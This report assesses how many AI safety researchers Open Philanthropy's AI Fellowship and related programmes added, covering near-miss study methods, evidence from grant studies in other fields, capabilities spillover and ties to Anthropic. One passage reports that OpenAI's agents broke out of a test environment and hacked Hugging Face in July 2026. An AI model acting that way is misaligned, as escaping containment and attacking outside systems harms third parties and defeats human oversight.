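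Coefficient Giving may know much more than it has published. Unpublished evaluations could justify its confidence, but outsiders can't check whether they include a comparison group or how they treat people who would have succeeded anyway. Kidd runs an organisation that depends on Coefficient Giving's money, so he has a reason to think well of its methods, but he also knows them better than his critics do.

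Some commenters wanted MATS to admit people by lottery from its best applicants for one round. Kidd objected that the mentors are volunteers who choose whom they work with, that the results would take 6–18 months to appear, and that choosing weaker applicants could be harmful when there may be only a few years left before very powerful AI. The auditor answered that a study of past applicants would avoid these problems because it wouldn't change who was admitted. ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, published an impact assessment in response to the audit and said it would try to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

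### Comparing winners with near-misses

A near-miss study compares the later careers of applicants who only just won an award with those of applicants who only just missed one. Among 400 applicants, the first was more promising than the 200th, but the eleventh may well have been as promising as the tenth. If only the tenth received an award, and the careers of many such pairs differ consistently, the award is probably the reason.

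Regression discontinuity is the usual way to estimate the effect of funding from application scores. In a hypothetical example, a scholarship goes to everyone who scores 80 or more out of 100. Among applicants who scored 65, 15% end up in AI safety. The share rises by one percentage point for each extra mark, reaching 29% among those who scored 79. On that trend it would be 30% at a score of 80, but it is 40%. The ten-point jump at the cutoff is the estimated effect of the scholarship.

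Simply comparing winners with losers would overstate the scholarship's effect. If the average winner scored 85 and the average loser 65, about 45% of the winners and 15% of the losers would be in the field. The scholarship caused ten percentage points of that 30-point gap, and the selection of higher-scoring applicants accounts for the other 20.

Comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff shows the award's effect only if the two groups are otherwise alike and the funder stuck to its scores. The groups are most plausibly alike when judges' scores are imprecise, as they seem to be in AI safety. One senior researcher rated 60 junior researchers and later rated them again with hindsight. The two who turned out strongest had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". If staff chose between applicants with equal scores by picking the one with a better chance of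 a lab job, some of the difference in hiring would come from their judgement and not from the award.

Even a perfect study of this kind measures the effect only near the cutoff. A commenter with experience of selecting people for training programmes objected that such programmes exist mainly for the best two or three participants, who may achieve more than all the others combined and who have no comparable near-miss applicants. When someone else raised a similar point, the auditor answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points apply to the AI Fellowship. An applicant with Noam Brown's record was probably well above the cutoff, so a study of borderline cases would reveal little about how the award affected him. But it would show what difference the last few awards in each class made, which a funder needs to know when deciding whether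 to make more.

### What such studies found in other fields

The clearest results come from the Netherlands. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied a national grant of €250,000 for researchers who had recently finished a PhD. Everyone above a fixed score won and everyone below it lost, which made the scheme well suited to regression discontinuity. (The Matthew effect, named after a verse in the Gospel, is the tendency of early winners to go on winning.)

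Winning an early award made a large difference to later funding. Of the applicants who barely won, 26% later received a larger mid-career grant, compared with 10% of those who barely lost. Within eight years, the narrow winners had received more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000, excluding the original award. By 2018, 10–16 years after the original competition, 28% of the narrow winners were full professors, compared with 19% of the narrow losers.

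But the winners' research was no better by the available measures, since Bol and colleagues found no jump at the cutoff in the number of papers or in how often they were cited. Part of the difference came from the narrow winners being more likely to apply for the mid-career grant (59% did, against 40% of the narrow losers), and this wasn't because the losers had left academia or moved abroad. The winners who applied also succeeded more often (about 44% of the time, against 25% for the losers), perhaps because the first grant impressed the reviewers or gave the winners time to write a better proposal.

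An AI Fellowship might have worked in the same way, by encouraging students to keep trying for competitive jobs and by giving employers a reason to look at them. The second effect is probably weaker at the labs than in academic funding. Reviewers of personal grants often have to judge a candidate's past achievements, including earlier grants. Anthropic gives applicants about eight hours of its own tests, so a fellowship might get someone an interview but would not help them pass a programming test.

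The Dutch effect may also be unusually large. *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science*, an announcement by the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), describes a search for the same pattern in over 100,000 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in four countries. Across all applicants, 26% of early winners and 15% of early losers won later, a gap of 11 points. Among applicants close to the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%. Comparing only these similar applicants therefore removed around four-fifths of the apparent benefit of winning, and there was roughly a one in eleven chance that the remaining gap was not a benefit. Most of these funders had no strict cutoff, so RoRI's team had to estimate where the line lay, as anyone studying the AI Fellowship might have to.

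These were grants to people who already had PhDs. The nearest parallel to the AI Fellowship is the US National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship, which both Perez and Jesse Mu held. The foundation publishes the names of the runners-up, who receive an "honorable mention" and no money. *Training across the academy* (Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino, 2021) compared 1,836 winners with 1,842 runners-up from 1995 to 2005. The foundation keeps its scores private, so the researchers could not compare applicants just above and below the cutoff. They matched students by field, type of university, year of application and earlier publications, among other things.

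The runners-up mostly went to graduate school anyway and supported themselves as research or teaching assistants. The comparison is therefore between a fellowship and ordinary funding, which is close to the choice most AI Fellows faced.

The effects were positive but small. A fellowship raised the chance of finishing the PhD by 2.5 percentage points, of taking a postdoctoral post by 5.7 points, and of having a first job in academic research by 4.3 points. It had no detectable effect on whether people went into research at all, in companies or universities, or on whether they got a permanent-track academic post straight away. Winners published somewhat more than they otherwise would have, but among the most prolific tenth of students, Graddy-Reed and colleagues found no increase in the number of papers and only weak evidence of more citations. AI Fellows, some of whom had well-known papers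 before they won, are probably more like that tenth than like the average winner.

Winners were about four percentage points more likely than runners-up to publish something with their adviser, which bears on the argument that a fellowship frees students from their supervisors. Professors may be more willing to collaborate with students they don't have to pay.

In a separate evaluation of the same fellowship, *Employment and Professional Productivity of Graduate Research Fellowship Program Fellows (1994–2011)*, Le and Bartolone (2015) reported that 54.8% of winners worked in higher education in 2012, compared with 50.7% of runners-up. A slightly smaller share of winners worked in the private sector, but that difference could be due to chance. Le and Bartolone also compared winners who had finished a PhD with a national sample of people with PhDs, and found a gap of ten percentage points in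 higher education employment. The gap between winners and runners-up, a closer comparison group, was less than half as large, although the two comparisons covered slightly different sets of winners.

| Award | Outcome | Winners | Runners-up | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch early-career grant (Bol and colleagues) | Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% | 16 |
| The same | Applied for one | 59% | 40% | 19 |
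| The same | Full professor in 2018 | 28% | 19% | 9 |
| Fourteen grant programmes (RoRI) | Won later funding | 20% | 18% | 2 |
| US graduate fellowship (Le and Bartolone) | Worked in higher education | 54.8% | 50.7% | 4.1 |
| The same | Worked in the private sector | 35.2% | 37.1% | −1.9 |

If the AI Fellowship worked like the National Science Foundation's, it moved a few students towards universities and hardly any towards companies. That would be consistent with the number of professors among the early fellows. But it might have worked differently, because Open Philanthropy, unlike the National Science Foundation, introduced its fellows to people who worry about AI and gave them a reading list on alignment. None of these studies measured whether an award can change the topic someone works on, which is the effect Open Philanthropy most wanted. Their main lesson is that when funders pick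 strong people, the award itself tends to account for a small part of the winners' later success.

### Is the AI Fellowship large enough to study?

Open Philanthropy could run its own near-miss study. It turned down more than 1,100 applications in the first four rounds, and most of those people's later careers are probably listed on their home pages or LinkedIn. It would need their consent or another lawful basis to use their applications, and would have to publish only totals, but the small number of winners is a bigger obstacle.

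Take the 41 named fellows and the 41 applicants who came closest to winning. Suppose that 30% of the near-misses now work in AI safety, inside or outside the labs. (This is an assumption, as nobody has published a follow-up.) Even if the award did nothing, luck would make the two groups differ a little. The typical size of such a difference, called the standard error, is

√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 41) ≈ 0.101, or 10.1 percentage points.

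By convention, researchers call a gap statistically significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors, which here is about 20 points. To have an 80% chance of getting a significant result, they need a true effect that is larger again by 0.84 standard errors:

(1.96 + 0.84) × 10.1 ≈ 28 percentage points.

The study could reliably detect an effect only if the award raised the share in AI safety from 30% to about 58%, or from 12 people to 24. A more exact formula puts the required increase at about 30 percentage points. Nothing in the table above is close to that. If the true effect were ten points, which would be a very good result for a scholarship, the study would miss it about five times out of six.

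Following more of the rejected applicants would let the study detect smaller effects, but having only 41 fellows limits the gain. With 82 near-misses, the smallest effect it could reliably detect falls to about 25 points, and with an unlimited number it would still be 20. Applicants further down the list are also less like the winners. A careful study would leave out the five 2022 fellows selected by the Future of Life Institute, since they did not win by beating Open Philanthropy's other applicants. With 36 people in each group, the smallest detectable effect rises to about 30 points.

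A study would need about 330 people in each group to detect a ten-point effect. The auditor proposes combining several programmes that use the same measures of success. MATS takes in around 100 people per cohort, so a few years of its applicants would be enough. However, this would measure the effect of a short mentoring programme rather than a five-year scholarship.

Some applicants who narrowly missed a fellowship may also have won a Future of Life Institute award, received a career development grant, or joined a group whose professor had Open Philanthropy's money. If they did as well as the fellows, it could mean either that none of the funding mattered or that all of it worked. Comparing the two groups would also overlook any student whom a professor could afford to take on because a fellow's costs were covered.

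A small study would still be worth doing. If fellows and near-misses entered the field at the same rate, it would be hard to argue that the award had transformed most winners' careers, because the study would very probably have detected an effect of 30 or 40 percentage points. Even a list of what the near-misses did, without statistics, would be better than the present evidence, which mostly covers winners.

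### How many researchers did the fellowship add?

Until someone does that study, the only way to put a number on the fellowship's effect is to multiply three guesses:

researchers added = fellows in lab safety teams × chance that the award was decisive × chance that the lab would not have filled the post equally well.

The values below are assumptions, chosen to be pessimistic, moderate and optimistic.

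| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows who joined lab safety teams | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Chance that the award was decisive | 5% | 15% | 40% |
| Chance that the post was not otherwise filled as well | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Researchers added | 0.025 | 0.45 | 3.6 |

At least six fellows are known to have joined the three main labs, most of them to work on safety, so five is about the lowest plausible number on those labs' safety teams. Fifteen would be over a third of all fellows, and since none of the 12 followed earlier is on such a team, just over half of the other 29 would have to have joined one.

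The chance that the award was decisive is probably low for this group. Four of the six also had funding from the National Science Foundation or the Future of Life Institute, and most had decided to work on safety before they won. The middle value of 15% allows for less visible effects, such as a conversation at a gathering or a recommendation from someone on the selection panel. The high value of 40% would mean that two in five would not have entered lab safety research without the award, which is hard to reconcile with their histories. The range extends that high because those histories are short and people's reasons for changing direction often go unrecorded.

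There is even less evidence for the third row. The figure would be 10% for a lab with many equally good applicants and 60% for a lab that finds hardly any.

At the middle values, the expected addition to lab safety teams is about half a researcher. If each of the ten fellows independently had a 4.5% chance of being a true addition, there is a 37% chance that the programme added at least one person. The high estimate of three or four people is possible, but it assumes optimistic values for all three guesses, as the low estimate assumes pessimistic ones.

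The five classes cost about $8.7 million, or roughly $19 million per added researcher at the middle values and $2.4 million at the high ones. That looks expensive as a way to staff the labs, even by the standards of AI salaries. But Open Philanthropy did not set up the fellowship to staff the labs, and the calculation leaves out the professors among the fellows, safety research at universities and non-profits, and the students the fellows later taught.

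Other kinds of funding may be more likely than the fellowships to have been decisive. Coefficient Giving prefers to give career development grants to people who lack other money, so the chance that a grant was decisive might be twice as high as for a fellowship, say 30%. Five grant recipients in lab safety teams would then count as much as ten fellows. The university grants are harder to fit into the formula, because one grant supports many people to different degrees. The chance might be well above 15% for Rohin Shah, who changed subject halfway through his PhD when he joined CHAI, but it would be close to zero for a student who would have worked with the same professor on the same topic anyway.

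The low and high columns differ by a factor of three in the number of fellows, eight in the chance that the award was decisive, and six in the chance that nobody else would have filled the post as well. A complete list of where all 41 fellows work would remove the uncertainty about the number of fellows, which is the smallest. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed an award could reduce the uncertainty about whether the award was decisive, but not by much with so few people.

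The third is perhaps the easiest to investigate, because in many cases the labs already know the answer. The auditor suggested asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if the chosen candidate had not applied. Among the organisations involved in or connected to the audit, only 80,000 Hours seems to have published anything of this kind. It noted that in 15 of its headhunting cases, the employer hired someone it had not otherwise been considering. This does not show whether the next candidate on the employer's list would have been as good.

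## Whether the funding also staffed capabilities research

Open Philanthropy's money may also have added people to capabilities research, which aims mainly to make AI systems more powerful, and any count of the safety researchers it added should allow for this. Two of the best-known AI Fellows went into capabilities research. If the fellowship helped them get there, it may have hastened the dangers it was meant to reduce. Some critics also object to funding that leads safety researchers into AI companies, because universities and non-profits then lose them.

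### Noam Brown and reasoning models

Noam Brown had built the poker program Libratus by the time Open Philanthropy chose him for its AI Fellowship in May 2018. Before his PhD, he had developed trading algorithms and, at the Federal Reserve, studied their effects on markets, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*. In February 2023, while still at Meta, he discussed the benefits of letting a program compute for longer before it acts, in an interview published as Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023). He moved to OpenAI later that year.

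Brown is probably among the fellows who have done the most to make AI more powerful. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Brown was on the research team, according to Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*, and by March 2025 he was leading OpenAI's research on reasoning.

But Brown's interest in the idea came from poker. In his 2026 lecture, he recalls that the yearly contest between poker programs had become a competition to build bigger models. Yet his team's program lost in 2015. He noticed that people think for a long time before a difficult decision and wondered whether programs should do the same, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI research lead Noam Brown thinks certain AI ‘reasoning’ models could’ve arrived* (2025).

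The award came more than a year after Libratus beat top players. It may have given Brown more freedom late in his PhD, but he very likely would have finished without it. He then spent several years at Meta, and OpenAI could judge him on his work there. The chance that the fellowship was decisive in getting him to OpenAI is probably no more than a few per cent.

The fellowship does not seem to have drawn him into safety research either. He had come across the subject before he won it. He recalls in The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore* that someone asked him in an online question session in late 2017 whether artificial general intelligence worried him.

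Brown believes that some kinds of reasoning model could have arrived 20 years earlier if researchers had known the right approach. If he is right that the field neglected this direction, one person who saw its promise could have sped up AI far more than a typical new employee. But DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google DeepMind followed o1 quickly, according to Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. They may have been close already, or copied the idea once they knew it worked.

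### Aidan Gomez and Cohere

Aidan Gomez was a more surprising choice for a funder worried about rapid progress in AI, because he was already trying to build much larger networks. His biography in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* also mentions a "humanist stance" on the uses of machine learning and their risks. He and Jakob Uszkoreit, a colleague at Google Brain, co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer with six others. Nearly all of today's large language models are based on that design.

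In 2019, the year he won the fellowship, Gomez co-founded Cohere, which trains language models and sells them to businesses. In 2023 he argued publicly that long-term threats from AI deserved study, but that debates about human extinction could distract politicians from more immediate harms. At least in public, he did not come to share the funder's priorities.

The award probably made little difference to Cohere. A $40,000 stipend does not pay for training large models, and investors would have cared much more about the transformer paper. Open Philanthropy can still be criticised for the choice, since it gave money and some prestige to research on scaling. It could defend the choice by pointing to the fellowship's broad mandate. That mandate was a reasonable risk in 2019, but it does not appear to have worked with Brown and Gomez.

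Open Philanthropy can't take credit for Ethan Perez's career at Anthropic without also accepting responsibility for Brown's at OpenAI. Both men had strong records before they won the fellowship, and both would probably have reached a lab anyway. This low counterfactual effect makes the fellowship look expensive as a source of safety researchers, but it also makes the fellowship a minor cause of capabilities research.

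### The argument over capacity building

The wider argument is about everything funders have done to interest talented people in AI risk. In the appendix to her 2026 essay, Asya Bergal accepts that capacity building can do harm, for instance by misrepresenting ideas, putting off potential supporters or giving power to people who make the field worse. She counts the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, among the substantial harms. Her best guess is still that the work has been very positive overall.

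A commenter replied that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic came, loosely speaking, from efforts to get people to care about AI risk. If those companies count as results of capacity building, the commenter wrote, it has probably done far more harm than good.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, found this plausible but not obvious. He argued that anyone who blames capacity building for all three companies must count its benefits just as broadly. These include a long public record of taking the problem seriously and a community that people can turn to now that AI alarms them. He thought those benefits might outweigh the acceleration.

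Habryka thinks some capacity building is very good and some very bad, and that the bad kind undermines what the good kind has achieved. As a rough test, he asked whether a programme mostly sends people to places where "the incentives will point towards building more powerful AI systems", or towards becoming more powerful themselves. He prefers programmes that put people in a position to help others understand what is happening. By this test, a grant that leads to a job at Anthropic looks doubtful, even if the job is on a safety team, while one that leads to a job at a university or non-profit looks better. He warned that no one-sentence test would sort every case.

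Bergal agreed with much of his reply about costs and benefits. She does not believe the acceleration was large enough that avoiding it would have gained much useful time. She argued that without a movement concerned about AI, society would face the same risks with less understanding and less time to prepare. She also expects future acceleration to be much smaller than any in the past, because so much money and talent now go into AI for other reasons.

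Her point about the future is stronger. A training programme that sends another ten engineers to companies with thousands of staff will hardly change how fast AI improves. Her point about the past is harder to assess, since nobody knows when comparable labs would have appeared without people who worried about AI. It also matters less for the AI Fellowship, which began after DeepMind and OpenAI were founded and had no known part in founding Anthropic.

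### How much is one safety researcher worth?

Ryan Kidd of MATS gave the most useful figure in the discussion. He wrote that MATS alumni work in safety and capabilities at a ratio of about 8 to 1, so about 11% of those in either kind of job work on capabilities. Another commenter had used an earlier alumni survey to calculate about three capabilities jobs for every 100 safety jobs, compared with 12 or 13 at Kidd's ratio.

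Both figures depend on how people describe their work. In *MATS alumni impact analysis*, one of three alumni who chose the capabilities label said the job covered both alignment and pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Surveys can also miss people who have drifted away, and *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that the 123 respondents to a 2025 survey were heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. Kidd said his figure came from data that follow careers over time, which may reduce this problem.

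Whether 8 to 1 is good enough depends on how one values the two kinds of researcher. Suppose the work of one safety researcher makes up for the harm done by *v* capabilities researchers. If a programme adds *s* people to safety and *c* to capabilities, then

net benefit = (*v* × *s*) − *c*,

measured in units of the harm done by one typical capabilities researcher. The programme breaks even when *v* = *c* ÷ *s*. At Kidd's ratio this is 1 ÷ 8, or about 0.13, so MATS would do more good than harm even if a safety researcher did only a fifth as much good as a capabilities researcher did harm.

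Most people in the field think *v* is well above one. Around 2023 MATS estimated that adding one typical participant to safety research was worth adding 5–10 typical capabilities researchers. Its staff thought safety had more easy problems left, and that most capabilities researchers worked on things that hardly mattered, such as image generation. Kidd now puts the figure closer to 100, though he said 10 would not be crazy.

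These are guesses by people who run a safety programme. Headcounts give a crude check. Olson counted 373 safety staff at four labs, which have roughly 28 other employees for each safety researcher. If increasing the safety staff by 1% does as much good as increasing the rest of the staff by 1% does harm, *v* is about 28. But many of the other employees work in sales, law or support. If only 3,000 of them build models, *v* falls to about 8.

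The table shows the break-even value under several assumptions. The first two rows cover the 12 fellows from the early classes whose careers are traced earlier in this report, using the looser and stricter definitions of safety research. Gomez was not one of the 12.

| Case | Added to safety | Harm, in typical capabilities researchers | Break-even value of *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early AI Fellows, loose definition | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |
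| Early AI Fellows, strict definition | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| MATS at 8 to 1 | 8 | 1 | 0.13 |
| MATS, if each safety researcher also does half the harm of a capabilities researcher | 8 | 5 | 0.63 |
| MATS, if the one capabilities researcher does 100 times the usual harm | 8 | 100 | 12.5 |

The fourth row allows for safety research that also makes AI more useful. The obvious example is training on human ratings, a method that OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017 and that OpenAI later used to help make ChatGPT. A commenter in the 2026 discussion worried that much alignment research improves today's products without solving the harder problem of controlling systems far more capable than people. If so, a researcher in a safety job can still speed up AI development.

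In the last row, the result depends on whose estimate of *v* is right. At MATS's old figure of 5–10, eight safety researchers would make up for 40–80 capabilities researchers, and the programme would do net harm. At Kidd's new figure of 100, they would make up for 800. Typical values are therefore a poor guide if one recruit becomes a capabilities researcher of Noam Brown's calibre. The table leaves out the possibility that a programme could also produce an exceptional safety researcher.

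The table also assumes that the funding was decisive equally often for people who went into capabilities and people who went into safety. It seems more likely that it was decisive more often for those who went into safety. MATS believes that most of its participants would have worked in AI or machine learning anyway, and the same was surely true of PhD students at Berkeley and Stanford. But if the funding was decisive for 40% of the people who went into capabilities and only 5% of those who went into safety, the break-even value for the early fellows under the strict definition would rise from 0.67 to 5.3.

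One could reject this kind of calculation altogether by doubting that extra alignment research helps much, as another commenter did, in which case *v* could be close to zero for most new researchers. One could also object that only the date when very powerful AI arrives matters, so no amount of safety research makes up for bringing it forward. Few people at Coefficient Giving or the labs seem to hold either view, but not holding them is part of why they chose to work there.

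### Safety researchers who leave independent work

A safety researcher who moves from a university to a lab gets access to unreleased models and far more computing power, and can influence what the company does. They also give up some freedom to choose topics and criticise their employer. The professors who joined labs made this trade, as did fellows who probably left their PhDs early.

Independent researchers proved useful in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in two non-profits, Redwood Research and METR, to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. An inquiry by OpenAI's own staff would have been less credible, and a rival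 lab could hardly have done it. If the labs hired most of the people capable of this work, few would be left to investigate them.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, seems to agree. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that organisations like Redwood would not exist without philanthropy, and said of AI companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". He added that government safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff. Yet Coefficient Giving also funds training programmes whose graduates the labs hire, so its grants work partly against each other.

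Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, was less sure than Bergal that many new employees on lab safety teams should build up the field instead. He did not know how many of them were capable of it, but said those who were should strongly consider it.

The AI Fellowship probably moved few people out of independent research, since most of the early fellows are still in academia. Short career grants and mentoring programmes are more open to the criticism, because they prepare people for jobs within months, and many of those jobs are at the labs.

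### Ties to Anthropic

The conflict-of-interest criticism is that a charity with personal and financial ties to Anthropic helped pay to train people whom Anthropic then hired.

The personal ties predate Anthropic. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who is now his wife and Anthropic's president. He has disclosed that she owns significant shares in the company. Karnofsky served on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025), and now works at Anthropic.

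Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was one of Anthropic's first investors and for a time a non-voting observer on its board, according to a New York Times article quoted by Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, the newspaper expected his investment to be worth billions of dollars. Moskovitz said that he and Cari Tuna had invested to promote safety, and he has worried publicly that AI is moving too fast for society to control.

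The AI Fellowship gave Anthropic very little financially. At least five fellows have worked there: Perez, Alex Tamkin, Jesse Mu, Collin Burns and Johannes Treutlein. Their awards total about $1.1 million at the average cost per fellow in their classes, and Open Philanthropy probably paid less because some left early. Anthropic raised more than $80 billion when it went public. Open Philanthropy had committed about two-thirds of the fellowship money by 2020, before Anthropic existed, so it cannot have planned those awards as a subsidy to the company.

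The criticism applies more strongly to later spending, such as Coefficient Giving's support for effective altruism's conferences. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for one in San Francisco in February 2026. That was over twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Anthropic can recruit at these events without having paid to build the community that attends them. But other employers can do the same, and helping people find safety jobs is one of the events' purposes.

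Some critics are more concerned with whom the funder turns down. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Rejected applicants have reason to suspect bad motives, and a funder may just doubt that a campaign will work. But the funder's main donor owns shares in a company that the campaign wants to restrain, which makes the suspicion hard to dispel. The publication Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, which suggests that few organisations in the field are free of such ties.

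To manage conflicts of interest, Open Philanthropy required grant investigators to list relevant family members, partners, close friends, past employers and financial interests, and to update the list at least once a year. Its lawyers then decided whether a staff member had to tell the people approving a grant about a conflict, have an independent reviewer assess the grant, or withdraw from the decision. Staff also could not trade shares in companies on a restricted list. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy allowed grants to people its staff knew because it believed that a ban would rule out some of its best opportunities.

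That is a fair defence in a small field, where the best judges of a researcher are often former colleagues. But since August 2017 the organisation's default has been to disclose such relationships only internally, so outsiders can't tell how often anyone withdrew from a decision. The public summary of the rules also doesn't mention the donors' own investments, which are the largest financial tie.

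Smith asked Berger about the impression that his organisation was the "Anthropic Foundation", and Berger said it was "definitely not". He said it had less of a personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI than others did, and that it shares notes and many priorities with the OpenAI Foundation. Moskovitz and Tuna were also early signatories of the Giving Pledge, promising to give away most of their wealth. If they keep this promise, most of their gains from Anthropic should go to charity.

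But a charity can also have a financial interest. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Coefficient Giving may receive much of it to distribute. The article in TNW points out that money for independent scrutiny of AI companies would then rise and fall with those companies' share prices. METR refuses donations from AI companies and their executives for this reason, while Epoch AI accepts money from large labs. Coefficient Giving could answer part of the criticism by publishing how many graduates of the programmes it funds go to each lab, and how many of them work on safety.
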